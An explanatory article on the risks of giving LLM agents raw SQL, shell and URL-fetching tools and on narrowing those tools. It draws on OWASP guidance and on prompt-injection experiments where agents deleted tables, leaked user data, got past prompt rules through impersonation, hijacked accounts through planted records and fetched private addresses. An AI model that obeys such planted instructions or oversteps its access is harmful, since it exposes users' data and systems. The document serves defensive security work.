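# Raw SQL, shell and web-request tools given to language model agents: why the design is insecure and what narrowing it achieves

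## How agents call tools, and what OWASP meant by insecure plugin design

A language model produces only text, so it needs other software to look up an order, edit a file or fetch a web page. In a language model agent, the model chooses an action, ordinary code carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model's output contains no further action. Each action is a call to a tool, which is a function that the code runs with arguments the model writes.

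Some tools accept only a simple value, such as an order number. Others accept a string that is a small program, such as a database query or a shell command. These are useful to developers because one such tool can replace hundreds of narrower ones. But anyone who can influence the model's text may be able to choose the program. OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a non-profit best known for its ranked lists of software risks, used to call this pattern "insecure plugin design". It no longer lists the pattern under that name, but it has kept much of the advice.

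### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a shop gives its staff an assistant that can query the orders database. The developer registers one tool, and the model receives a definition of it along with the conversation, roughly like this:

```
name:         run_query
description:  Runs a SQL query on the orders database and returns the rows.
parameters:   query (string)
```

SQL is the standard language for reading and changing databases of this kind. The last line is the parameter schema, which lists the tool's arguments and their types. The model does not see the rest of the tool, including its code.

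An employee asks how many orders went out late in March. The model writes a tool call with the name `run_query` and, as its argument, a SQL statement that counts late orders. The call is text, and nothing runs until the program around the model passes it to the tool handler, the ordinary code that receives the arguments and carries out the action. The handler connects to the database under its own account, sends the statement, and turns the returned rows into text. The model reads that text and either answers the question or writes another call.

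The handler holds the database password, not the model, and it runs whatever statement it receives with that account's permissions. The statement doesn't record who composed it, so the database gives the same treatment to a query that a manager wanted, a query that the model got wrong, and a query that a stranger manipulated the model into producing.

A database that executes SQL is an interpreter, meaning a component that executes text as instructions. A command shell, which runs typed commands on an operating system, is another. A tool is open-ended when its argument is a free string that an interpreter executes or a network client follows. Here is one of each common kind:

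| Open-ended tool | What the model writes | What acts on the string | What the string can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| `run_query(query)` | a SQL statement | the database | every table and operation that the handler's account permits |
| `run_command(command)` | a line of shell | the command shell | files, programs and connections open to the handler's process |
| `fetch_url(url)` | a web address | a web client | any address that the handler's machine can contact |

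Unlike the SQL and shell tools, the web-request tool takes an address rather than a program. But the address determines where the handler's machine sends the request, and that machine may be inside a private network that outsiders cannot enter. Server-side request forgery (SSRF) is an attack that makes a server send a request to an address the attacker chose.

A narrow tool performs one fixed operation and takes only typed, range-checked parameters. The shop could offer `count_late_orders`, which takes a month from 1 to 12 and a year. The developer writes the SQL once, and the model supplies the two numbers.

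### Tools from strangers: the Model Context Protocol

In the shop example, one developer wrote both the assistant and the tool. Now these are often written by different people. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), introduced by Anthropic in November 2024, is an open standard for connecting agents to tools, and an MCP server is a program that offers tools through it. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes how a host application, such as the code editor Cursor, keeps one connection to each server. When a server connects, it registers its tools, and the host shows the model each tool's name, description and input schema. A call then works much as it did in the shop.

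MCP specifies the format of these messages. It does not enforce privilege boundaries or ensure that a tool's code matches its description, as Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *VIPER-MCP*, a paper on auditing MCP servers automatically. They add that many servers run with direct access to local files, processes and networks.

Every MCP tool declares typed parameters, but this doesn't solve the problem, because a parameter can be typed as a string, and a statement that deletes a table is a valid string. A schema restricts an argument to a short list of values or a range of numbers only if the developer writes that restriction into it.

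### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the user types it. If the shop opened its assistant to the public, a customer could tell it to ignore its earlier rules and list every customer's address.

Indirect prompt injection comes from data that the model reads while working. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives the example of a personal assistant that summarises incoming mail. An attacker sends a message telling the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. The mailbox owner has typed nothing unusual and may never open the message.

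The weakness behind both forms is that instructions and data all reach the model as text. MCP does not enforce a boundary between the two, and Shen and colleagues hold that a model cannot reliably tell retrieved data from commands to obey. An attacker can therefore reach the model through the last step of a tool call, where the result comes back as text. In the shop, a customer could put instructions into an order's delivery note. The next time a member of staff asks about that order, `run_query` returns the note, the model reads it, and its next query may be one the customer wanted.

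Sun and colleagues assume an attacker who only influences the language the agent processes, without calling the server's functions or tampering with protocol messages. The agent then selects the tool, fills in arguments of the right type and sends them. They note that a model may refuse or rewrite an argument that looks plainly malicious. That makes an attack less likely, but a developer can't treat it as a control, because the same model has to judge every call correctly.

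### The 2023–24 entry

"Insecure Plugin Design" was entry *LLM07* in OWASP's Top 10 for large language model (LLM) applications in 2023 and 2024, when tools were usually called plugins. OWASP's main complaint was that plugins tend to accept free text from the model without validation or type checking. It attributed this partly to limits on how much text a model could handle at once. That explanation applies less now that models can handle far more text, but accepting a single string is still the least work for the developer.

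Among the faults in the entry are these:

- A plugin accepts raw SQL or programming statements instead of parameters.
- A plugin takes everything in a single text field instead of in distinct parameters.
- A plugin accepts a configuration string that can override all its settings.
- A plugin treats everything the model writes as if the user had written it, and acts without further authorisation.

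In one of OWASP's attack scenarios, a weather plugin accepts a base URL, the first part of a web address, and the model adds the query to it. A malicious user supplies a domain they control, and whatever that domain returns goes into the model's input. A web-request tool can therefore both send a request somewhere it shouldn't go and bring back text that carries an injection.

In another scenario, a plugin accepts WHERE clauses, the part of a SQL statement that selects rows, as "advanced filters" and appends them to a statement the developer has already written. OWASP treats this as an opening for a SQL attack because the appended part is still SQL, even though the developer wrote most of the statement. In a third scenario, the free string is a connection string, which tells a plugin which data store to open. An attacker can change the names in it to reach stores that belong to someone else.

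OWASP recommends three ways to handle plugin input, in order of preference. Plugins should enforce "strict parameterized input wherever possible", with checks on type and range. Where that is impossible, the developer should add a second layer that parses the request into typed calls and validates them. Where the application needs free-form input, the developer should inspect it for harmful operations. Alongside these measures, OWASP also recommends least privilege (giving an account only the permissions its task needs), proper authentication, and requiring a person to confirm any sensitive action.

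In OWASP's advice, "parameterized" describes the tool's interface, but it can be confused with parameterised queries, which are used inside the handler. In a parameterised query, the developer fixes the structure of the SQL statement before any values go in, so that values cannot become commands. If a tool's only argument is the entire SQL statement, the developer cannot fix the structure in the handler, because the caller has already supplied it.

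The OWASP entry bases its argument on plugin design and includes no measurements. It does not show how often plugins had these faults, or how much more typed parameters prevent than inspection does. Its ranking of the remedies is plausible on general security grounds, but it needs testing.

### What became of the category

OWASP's 2025 list has no plugin entry. LLM07 is now System Prompt Leakage, and *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a guide to the changes from the training company Secure Code Warrior, lists Insecure Plugin Design as one of two items that OWASP removed. Its content fits most naturally under Excessive Agency, but it would be too strong to say that OWASP merged the two, because Excessive Agency was already on the earlier list, one place below the plugin entry, and its 2025 text does not mention the old category.

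Insecure plugin design overlaps in substance with Excessive Agency, which OWASP defines as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, whatever caused the model to malfunction. The trigger can be prompt injection or hallucination, so by this definition an open-ended tool is hazardous even without an attacker. The root causes are too much functionality, too many permissions or too much autonomy.

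Under functionality, OWASP tells developers to avoid "open-ended extensions" where possible, such as tools that run a shell command or fetch a URL. "Extension" is its 2025 word for a tool. If an application needs to write output to a file, a developer could give the model a shell tool, but that would also let any other shell command run. OWASP recommends a tool that only writes files. On permissions, the entry describes an agent that recommends products to customers. It might need to read one table of products, so its database account should allow only that. OWASP also wants the systems behind the tool, rather than the model, to decide whether an action is allowed.

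The 2025 Excessive Agency entry drops the warnings about raw SQL as an argument, single text fields and appended WHERE clauses. It mentions SQL only as a permissions problem, in which a tool meant for reading connects with an account that can also write. It recommends "more granular functionality", which is vaguer than the earlier advice to check the type and range of a tool's parameters. The earlier advice on validating what the model writes seems closer to another 2025 entry, Improper Output Handling, which covers software that passes model output along without enough scrutiny. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by a board director of OWASP's generative AI project, lists SSRF and remote code execution among the results of that fault. A developer who reads only the Excessive Agency entry will learn to avoid shell tools, but could still ship `run_query` with a read-only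 account and believe they had followed the advice.

OWASP released its newest LLM list in September 2026 and says that it checked the community's judgement against thousands of real incidents for this edition (OWASP, 2026). Prompt injection stayed first and Excessive Agency rose from sixth place to third, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists Improper Output Handling last. These ranks are weak evidence about open-ended tools, because Excessive Agency also covers surplus permissions and missing approvals, and its rank does not separate the three.

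OWASP (2025) released a separate list for agents in December of that year, which divides the old plugin problem among several entries. Agent Goal Hijack covers the injection itself. Unexpected Code Execution includes shell commands triggered by crafted prompts or poisoned inputs. Tool Misuse and Exploitation covers legitimate tools that an agent uses harmfully. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the list, illustrates this entry with a tool that accepts requests such as "clean old items". An attacker gets the agent to treat valid records as old and delete them, then to send the data out through a mail tool it is allowed to use, with every step staying within policy. Sotiropoulos summarizes the mitigations as "Don't give agents broad privileges or open-ended tools."

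OWASP's third list, for MCP, is still in beta. It has an entry for command injection and execution, in which an agent builds and runs commands from untrusted input without proper validation. It also has a separate entry for prompt injection, which OWASP compares to SQL injection with the model as the "interpreter". The comparison is fair up to a point, but a shell always executes a command as written, whereas a model may not follow a planted instruction. With an open-ended tool, the attacker must first get the model to follow the instruction, which may fail, but the tool then runs whatever command the model issues.

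### Access by mistake and access by design

OWASP's lists tend to group together two situations that need different fixes. In one, a tool called `save_report` accepts a file name and some text, and its handler saves the file by pasting the name into a shell command. A name containing certain characters will end that command and start another. Nobody meant this tool to run arbitrary commands, and its description doesn't mention that it can. The developer can fix it by writing the file through an ordinary library function, and the tool will still do everything it was meant to do.

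This is a problem for OWASP's file-writing example, because from the outside `save_report` looks just like the narrow tool that OWASP recommends. A narrow interface helps only if the handler behind it is narrow too. Sun and colleagues found this kind of flaw in the file-writing tool of bytebot, a popular open-source agent.

With `run_command`, a shell also executes text that an attacker may have chosen, but the code contains no error. The tool is designed to run arbitrary commands, so a fix that prevented this would remove its function. The remaining options are to replace it with narrow tools, check each string before it runs, reduce the account's permissions, or run the interpreter in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and credentials a program can reach.

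Vulnerability research usually counts only unintended flaws. Sun and colleagues check whether a tool's argument can reach a dangerous function without passing a safeguard, but they exclude tools meant to run arbitrary commands because calling such a tool is expected behaviour. This is sensible when looking for bugs, since there is nothing to report to the maintainer. However, totals from such a scan omit the most open tools, and a server that offers the model a full shell can pass with no findings.

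Some tools fall between the two. A developer who lets a tool accept a WHERE clause wants to allow only enough SQL to filter rows, but ends up allowing more. Similarly, a database tool with a read-only mode is meant to run SQL that the model wrote while blocking every statement that changes data. Whether the block works depends on how well the handler or the database can tell which statements change data.

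## Why a free string hands over the interpreter's authority

Through a tool, an agent can cause any effect that some accepted argument would produce when the handler runs it with its own credentials. If A is the set of arguments the tool accepts and c stands for the handler's credentials, then

```
reach of the tool = { effect(a, c) : a in A }
```

`run_query` accepts any SQL statement, so a call can do anything the database account is permitted to do. `count_late_orders` accepts only a month and a year within a set range, and all any call does is return one number.

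The model does not appear in this formula. It chooses which member of A runs, so it affects how likely a harmful call is, but it can't remove an effect from the set. An attacker therefore doesn't need the database password, only a prompt injection that influences the model's choice of argument. A mistake by the model, with no attacker involved, can cause any of the same effects.

An experiment by Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, shows the difference between what a tool can reach and how likely a model is to misuse it. They built an assistant for a concert-ticket site and gave it one tool, which fetches any web address and deliberately does no checking. They then tried to make seven models fetch addresses on a private administrative interface. Llama 3.3 70B did so in all forty direct attempts, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Gemini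 3 Pro refused to probe for open ports, but in all ten attempts it called an address that changes data. Each set of ten ran inside one conversation, so the attempts aren't independent, and stronger models have come out since. But the tool could reach the same addresses with all seven models, which differed only in how likely they were to fetch them.

Under the formula, a developer can reduce a tool's reach by accepting fewer arguments or using weaker credentials. If the account behind `run_query` can read only a public product catalogue, the tool is a modest risk even though it accepts any SQL. But an open-ended tool has to handle every question anyone might reasonably ask, so its account needs broader permissions.

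### The confused deputy

Security engineers met this problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users ran a compiler and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

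The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and the user supplied the file's name. According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and could not specify which it was using for a given write.

Hardy also explains why checking the file name would not have worked. The compiler could not refuse all files in other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. It could not refuse its own directory by name, because that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have legitimate access to it. Refusing only the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have had to update a list of them whenever a new one appeared. A denylist of SQL keywords or web addresses has the same weaknesses.

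Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe the model in some tool-using applications as a confused deputy. Strictly, the deputy is the model and the handler together, because the handler holds the credentials. They are worse off than the compiler in one respect. The compiler's code received the file name from the user as a separate item, whereas the handler receives one finished SQL statement, in which nothing shows which parts came from a stranger.

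Hardy's remedy is the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and carries the permission to use it. The user would hand the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user who may not write to the billing file would have no capability for it to hand over. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later formally defined freedom from such attacks and proved that capabilities and ordinary access control are fundamentally different. The security company Semgrep recommends capabilities for AI agents in its post *Security Like It's 1977* (2026). Most databases and shells don't offer capabilities in Hardy's sense, but a developer can still get part of the benefit by letting ordinary code choose the resource, so that the model never names it.

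### SQL: structure first, values later

OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* illustrates SQL injection with a program that looks up an account balance. The program appends whatever it receives as the customer's name to a SQL statement and sends the result to the database. The database receives a single piece of text, with nothing marking where the developer's part ends and the name begins. If the "name" contains SQL, the database executes it along with the rest.

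A parameterised query for the same task has a placeholder where the name will go:

```
PREPARE balance (text) AS
    SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = $1;
```

PostgreSQL's manual page *PREPARE* says that the database parses and analyses the statement when it is prepared, then plans and executes it when a separate command supplies the value. By then the statement has one condition, with one empty slot. A value full of SQL keywords goes into the slot as an odd-looking name, and the search probably finds nobody. PostgreSQL sometimes analyses a prepared statement again, for instance after a change to a table, but it uses the developer's original text, with the placeholder still in it. The manual presents this order of work as a way to save time on repeated queries, but it also prevents the value from adding SQL to the statement.

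Placeholders can stand only for values, not for table names, column names or sort directions. For these, OWASP recommends that code pick from a fixed list, and it regards user-supplied table names as a sign of poor design. A tool with a `sort_by` parameter should therefore offer a short list of options, each of which the handler maps to a column name.

With `run_query`, the model writes the command, the tables and the conditions, so there is no developer-written query to put placeholders in. The handler could still run `PREPARE` on the model's text, but PostgreSQL accepts any SELECT, INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE or MERGE statement there, and would protect the structure of a statement that deletes rows just as it would one that counts them.

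A somewhat better tool would have the model write placeholders in the query and pass the values in a separate list. This prevents accidents, such as the apostrophe in a customer's name like O'Brien breaking the query. It does not stop an attacker who has persuaded the model to write a different query. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also conclude that prepared statements remain necessary for values but are insufficient when the model generates the query's structure. For that case they rely on read-only database roles, allowlists of tables and checks on the parsed statement.

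### When a database can start programs

A SQL tool can do more than read and change data. PostgreSQL's *COPY* describes a command that moves data between tables and files, and can also exchange data with a program that the database server starts through a shell. Microsoft's *xp_cmdshell (Transact-SQL)* describes a SQL Server stored procedure that opens a Windows command shell and passes it a string. An agent whose database account may use either feature can run shell commands, even if the developer registered only a SQL tool.

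Both vendors restrict access. PostgreSQL lets only superusers, who have unlimited rights in the database, and accounts with a specific role start programs. Microsoft disables its procedure by default on new installations and advises against using it in new code (*xp cmdshell server configuration option*). These restrictions work well for an ordinary account but poorly for an administrator's. In 2025 a PostgreSQL user proposed an option to build the database without the ability to start programs. Heikki Linnakangas (2025), a PostgreSQL developer, replied that a superuser has many other ways to get a shell and that "there is no security boundary there."

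A developer who connects `run_query` through an administrator's account, perhaps because it was the one at hand, lets the agent run programs on the server as well as query the database. Checking whether the account can change tables won't reveal this, because PostgreSQL's `COPY ... TO PROGRAM` can send the results of a plain SELECT to a program without altering a row. The developer also has to check the account's roles.

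### Shell commands and the options inside them

MITRE's *CWE-78*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes two forms of command injection. In the first, the developer chooses the program in advance and takes only an argument from outside, as in `save_report`, the tool that pasted a file name into a shell command. In the second, outside input selects the entire command, as in `run_command`. MITRE says developers who make the second mistake didn't intend any untrusted person to reach the command, but probably overlooked a way in. Untrusted people can reach an agent's command through any text the model reads.

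The equivalent of a parameterised query is a list of separate arguments. OpenStack's *Use subprocess securely*, guidance from an open-source cloud project, gives the example of a function that checks whether a server responds. The unsafe version puts the server's name into a command string for the shell, which treats certain characters as the start of a new command. The safe version is:

```
subprocess.check_output(["ping", "-c", "1", server], shell=False)
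```

Given this list, the operating system starts `ping` without a shell and passes `server` to it as one argument, whatever characters it contains. However, the documentation for Python's *subprocess*, the module used here, notes that Windows may still run batch files in a shell, in which case Python will not have escaped the arguments.

The list fixes where each argument begins and ends, but the program that receives an argument still interprets it. Many programs treat an argument that begins with a hyphen as an option that changes what they do. MITRE's *CWE-88* describes a script that shows the details of one file and accepts only file names made of letters, digits, underscores and hyphens. That rule excludes every character a shell would treat as a separator. But a name that starts with a hyphen passes the check, and the listing program treats it as an option and can list the whole directory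 tree. An argument list would not have prevented this, because the program finds the option inside a single argument.

A directory listing is a mild result, but some programs have options that write files or start other programs. MITRE cites a flaw in PHPMailer, a library for sending mail. The library checked that the sender's address was well formed, but a well-formed address may contain spaces, and the mail program could read what followed as further options. For the directory script, MITRE suggests three possible fixes:

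- Put the marker `--` before the file name, which tells the listing program that no more options follow.
- Require the name to begin with a letter or digit.
- Do the work with an internal function instead of an external program.

The last fix is the most thorough, since it removes the second program and its options altogether.

Changing the parameter of `run_command` from a string to a list does not make the tool safe, because the model still chooses the first item, which is the program, and that program can be a shell.

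### Web addresses and connection strings

A web address also has parts, such as a scheme like `https`, a host and a path, and `fetch_url` lets the model choose all of them. MDN's *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* describes a server that fetches images from any address a client supplies. A client can name a machine on the company's internal network, and the server will relay the response. If the server accepts the `file` scheme, the client may be able to read the server's own files. Even when the server doesn't relay the response, the status code or the delay can reveal whether something is at that address. OWASP's *A10 2021 Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* (2021) adds that most cloud providers run a metadata service at an internal address, from which an attacker can read sensitive information about the machine.

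Checking the address before sending the request is not enough if the web client follows redirects automatically. An attacker can supply an address that passes the check, and its host can then redirect the client to one that was never checked. MDN recommends that servers not follow redirects automatically, and that they apply the same checks to each new address.

For web requests, the counterpart of a fixed query is an address that the handler builds. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend this for their ticket site, with the model supplying an event identifier and the application deciding which address to contact. A numeric identifier cannot change the host, but the handler has to encode or restrict a string identifier because slashes and dots could move the request to another path on the same host.

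A connection string parameter, as in OWASP's plugin example, raises the same problem for data stores. The developer can replace it with a choice between, say, `products` and `manuals`, and keep the connection strings in the handler's configuration.

Some agents can't work this way. A research assistant that reads whatever pages a search turns up has to supply the addresses itself, so its developer has to restrict what the handler's machine can contact instead. In the ticket-site experiment, the administrative interface's only protection was refusing connections from other machines, and the agent ran on the same machine. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend blocking internal destinations by default and requiring a login on administrative interfaces, so that a request's origin alone doesn't grant access.

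### Three tools for the same job

Suppose the shop now opens a support agent to its customers, who log in and ask about their orders. The developer is considering three tools, any of which would let the agent answer. An order's status is pending, shipped, delivered or cancelled. To isolate the effect of the interface, assume that each tool's handler uses the same database account, which can read and change every table. Assume also that a hostile customer can get the model to make any call the tool accepts.

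| Tool | Calls it accepts | What a hostile customer can reach |
|---|---|---|
| `run_sql(query)` | any SQL statement | all data in the shop's database, to read, change or delete |
| `search_orders(customer_id, status, limit)` | 200 for each customer number | the orders of every customer, to read |
| `list_my_orders(status, limit)` | 200 | the customer's own orders, to read |

With `run_sql`, the customer can read other people's addresses, change prices or delete the orders table. If the database account may also start programs, the customer can run commands on the database server.

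`search_orders` rules out most of this. Its handler contains one parameterised query on one table, and no argument can turn that query into a deletion. But `customer_id` is an integer, so it can hold any customer's number. If the shop has 100,000 customers, 20 million different calls pass the tool's type and range checks. Parameterisation doesn't help either, because the attacker isn't injecting any SQL. OWASP's cheat sheet warns of this case, in which an attacker replaces a permitted value with one that the application may access but the attacker may not.

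Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a publicly reported case in which a shop's chatbot took an order number from the conversation and looked it up without checking whose order it was. The chatbot then gave out other customers' email and delivery addresses. The order numbers followed a predictable pattern and nothing limited the rate of requests, so an outsider could work through the numbers.

A developer might try to repair `search_orders` by putting the customer's number in the prompt and telling the model to use no other. Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues tried this on a test site with an assistant that wrote SQL, described in *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*. The site's code put the logged-in user's real number into the prompt, but the model, GPT-3.5, accepted a user's claim to be someone else. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian had no success with similar techniques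 against newer models, so this attack is now harder. The design is still weak, because the prompt only influences which number the model writes, and the handler accepts any number.

`list_my_orders` takes the number from the login session instead:

```
def list_my_orders(args, session):
    status = one_of(args["status"], STATUSES)
    limit  = integer_between(args["limit"], 1, 50)
    return db.query(
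        "SELECT order_id, placed_on, status FROM orders "
        "WHERE customer_id = %s AND status = %s "
        "ORDER BY placed_on DESC LIMIT %s",
        (session.customer_id, status, limit))
```

The website created `session` when the customer logged in, and the model can neither see nor write it. No argument of `list_my_orders` can specify another customer's number, so even if a user convinces the model that they are someone else, the tool won't return that person's orders. For shell commands, MITRE similarly advises keeping as much of the data as possible out of outside control, for instance by storing it in the session.

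Four statuses and fifty limits make 200 possible calls, all with the same structure. A call with a limit of 50 returns everything that calls with lower limits would return for the same status, so a hostile customer can get all the available data in four calls, at most 200 rows about their own orders. The developer can also run all 200 calls against a test account and inspect every result, which nobody could do for `run_sql`.

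The result depends on the handler enforcing the ranges itself, regardless of what the schema specifies, and on the session belonging to the person in the conversation. The account can still read and change every table, so a developer who forgot the condition on `customer_id` would expose everyone's orders. OWASP also recommends reducing the account's permissions, for example by limiting its access to a view, a stored query that shows only part of a table.

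`search_orders` may be the right tool for the shop's own staff, because their work covers every customer. The handler should then check from the session that the caller is a member of staff. The tool can still reach every order, so a planted instruction could make the model look up any customer's orders during a staff session.

### What narrowing leaves open

A narrow tool limits which calls are possible, but it can't ensure that the user wanted the call that runs. Suppose the shop adds `cancel_my_order(order_id)`, and its handler checks that the order belongs to the customer. If planted text leads the model to cancel an order the customer is waiting for, the check still passes. The handler can also apply business rules, such as refusing to cancel an order that has already shipped. But the order number doesn't show whether the customer asked for the cancellation, so the handler would have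 to get confirmation from the customer.

Repetition matters for tools that change something. Calling `list_my_orders` a thousand times reveals no more than calling it four times, but a refund tool capped at £20 per call can pay out £1,000 over fifty calls, so its handler needs to limit the total as well as each call.

Narrow tools can also be harmful in combination, because the model can pass one tool's output to another. An agent with `list_my_orders` and a tool that sends email to any address can send a customer's order history to a stranger, and neither tool's handler will detect a problem. OWASP noted in its 2023–24 plugin entry that the harm often depends on a failure to track authorisation across plugins.

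A combination of narrow tools can recreate an open-ended one. For example, a coding agent might have one tool that writes text files inside a project folder and another, `run_tests()`, that takes no arguments. The agent can write any program as a test and then run it. A developer therefore has to work out what the whole set of tools can do over sequences of calls, and the effort grows with each tool added.

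Typed parameters restrict a tool's inputs but not its outputs. In one of the ticket-site attacks, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian planted an instruction in a concert review, and an innocent user then asked about the concert. When the prompt contained no protective rules, two of the seven models followed the instruction and fetched the private address, one in six of ten attempts and the other in five. A narrow `get_reviews(event_id)` would have returned the same review, which could still have misled the model. But the model would have had no tool that could fetch the private address.

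Sometimes an attack succeeds without any further tool call. Pedro and colleagues put text in a job posting on their test site, and this text led the assistant to tell other users that there were no jobs. The assistant had only looked up the postings, as it was supposed to, and a narrow tool such as `search_jobs(city, limit)` could have returned the same posting.

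## Controlled attacks on assistants that write SQL

The planted job posting was one of seven attacks that Pedro and colleagues tried on their test site. The site's chatbot worked much like an assistant with `run_query`, and nearly every attack succeeded. The models are from 2023, so the success rates are out of date, but the reasons the attacks worked still apply to newer systems.

### The job-market site

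The site was a small job marketplace with a chatbot. Its database had a table of job postings and a table of users with their email addresses and phone numbers. The chatbot's account could read every table and run any kind of SQL statement. Like any visitor, the attacker had only a browser, the chat box and the forms for adding data to the site. The attacker didn't know the table names but could get the chatbot to reveal them.

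The researchers built the chatbot with LangChain, a popular framework for connecting language models to other software. At the time, LangChain offered two ready-made components for databases, the SQL chain and the SQL agent. The SQL chain allowed one query per question. LangChain put the user's question and a description of the tables into a prompt, and the model wrote a query. LangChain ran the query and added the result to the same prompt, and the model wrote the answer. The SQL agent let the model write several queries before it answered, reading each result before writing the next. The researchers also rebuilt the site with LlamaIndex, a rival framework, and the same attacks worked there because its SQL code was very similar.

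They ran each attack 20 times with GPT-3.5, on both the chain and the agent where possible:

| Attack | Protective rules in the prompt? | Success, chain | Success, agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table | no | 100% | 100% |
| Change records | no | 100% | 100% |
| Copy out the users table | no | 100% | 100% |
| Change data despite a rule against it | yes | 100% | 100% |
| Read another user's data despite a rule against it | yes | 100% | 100% |
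| Plant text that falsifies answers to other users | yes | 100% | 60% |
| Plant text that sets off a series of queries | yes | does not apply | 100% |

The researchers refined their prompts until they worked, selected the seven attacks as examples from many, and set the model to give nearly the same output each time. A result of 100% therefore means that a prompt that had already worked kept working. It doesn't show that a stranger's first attempt would succeed.

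### Why the attacks worked

The first three attacks needed no trickery. LangChain's default prompt covered how to write correct PostgreSQL and how many rows to fetch, but did not limit what a user could ask for. So when a user asked to delete a table, the model wrote the statement and LangChain ran it.

The researchers then added rules to the prompt. One rule prohibited statements that change data, and another restricted results to the logged-in user. The rules stopped a blunt request to ignore them and delete the users table, but no other part of the system checked whether the query obeyed them. More elaborate wording got past the first rule, and a user's claim to be someone else got past the second. Pedro and colleagues know of no way to write a prompt that is provably safe against every input.

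In the chain, planted text reaches the model after the only query has run, so it can falsify the answer but can't cause another query. The same attack was less reliable against the agent. When it failed, the agent either omitted the planted posting or listed it with the other jobs.

The problem is worse for the agent, because it reads the planted text while it can still write queries. In the seventh attack, the agent read a planted record while answering a user's ordinary question, then changed a victim's email address to the attacker's. That change would let the attacker take over the account through password recovery. The agent then ran another query to answer the original question, so the user saw nothing odd.

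### Seven models and five applications

The researchers repeated the last four attacks with GPT-4, a later version of GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2, Meta's Llama 2, and the open models Vicuna, Guanaco and Tulu. Guanaco and Tulu made too many mistakes to run the agent. All four attacks worked on the other five models, but the multi-step attack worked less cleanly on PaLM 2 and Llama 2. It changed the victim's email address, but the model then either mentioned the change in its answer or got stuck repeating the update.

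Pedro and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty with complicated instructions, not to their noticing an attack. This matters for any claim that better models are safer, because a failed attack can mean either that the model resisted or that it wasn't capable enough to carry out the attacker's plan. A more capable model may be better both at resisting attacks and at carrying them out.

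GPT-4 was the most resistant model, and only complex prompts worked against it. The tests on five open-source applications from GitHub give a better idea of how much protection that resistance offered. The researchers installed the applications on their own machines and hired two security analysts, who each had up to three hours per application. Counting each attack separately for each application and model, there were 23 cases in which an attack was possible, and the analysts succeeded in 22 of them. In the remaining case, the application sometimes crashed for unrelated reasons, but the attack failed even when the application didn't crash.

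The researchers also trained a small language model to write attack prompts and gave it up to 40 attempts per case. It succeeded in 11 of the 23, and the split between the two target models is striking:

| Model in the application | Cases | Analysts succeeded | Automated generator succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | 12 | 12 | 2 |

GPT-4 stopped most of the low-effort automated attacks but none of the attacks by people who had a few hours to work on them. The attack generator was modest and had been trained on prompts for a different site, so a better one would probably have done more damage.

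### What stopped attacks outright

The 23 cases exclude some attacks because two of the applications made them impossible. Dataherald's own code blocked any statement that writes to the database, which ruled out both the direct attack on the data and the multi-step attack. Na2SQL ran exactly one query per question, so a planted record could not trigger a second query.

These limits don't depend on the model, so Dataherald will reject a DELETE statement even if an attacker persuades the model to write one. *Words Become SQL* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025), a later article on the same experiments, describes such constraints as blocking entire classes of attack. But each constraint covers only its own class. Na2SQL would still run a destructive query if a user asked for one directly, because deleting a table takes only one query. In both applications, planted records could still falsify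 the answers. Some of the applications also cut off long query results, which hindered the analysts but didn't stop them.

The researchers went on to build more checks around the query, in a set of defences called LangShield.

### Planted instructions and newer models

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian failed to repeat such attacks on newer models, but they did not try to improve the prompts. Other researchers who have put more effort into attacking agents with SQL tools still succeed, though their success rates vary widely.

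*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tests an office assistant with five models from 2025. One agent receives employees' questions and passes work to two others, one that writes SQL and one that sends email. The database has a public table and a private table that contains social security numbers. The SQL agent can read the private table only when the person asking has permission. An attacker without permission writes instructions into a text field of the public table and waits for a colleague with permission to ask a question that retrieves that record. An attack counts as a success only if the numbers reach the attacker's email address.

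Each model went through 3,000 runs. GPT-4.1 mini leaked the numbers about once in every 4 to 9 attempts, Gemini 2.5 Flash once in 9 to 20, and GPT-4.1 once in 17 to 56, depending on the size of the database and whether the attacker knew the table names. The reasoning model o4-mini leaked them only once, and Claude Sonnet 4 never did.

Naik and colleagues then removed the email agent and changed the attacker's goal to copying the private numbers into the public table. Claude Sonnet 4 failed about once in 78 attempts on the smallest database, and once in 450 to 500 on the larger ones. When they also removed the first agent, leaving only the SQL agent, the model again never failed. These figures are from runs where the attacker didn't know the table names. The researchers hypothesise that training had made the model wary of suspicious email addresses. If so, its perfect score against the email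 attack came from recognising that form of the attack.

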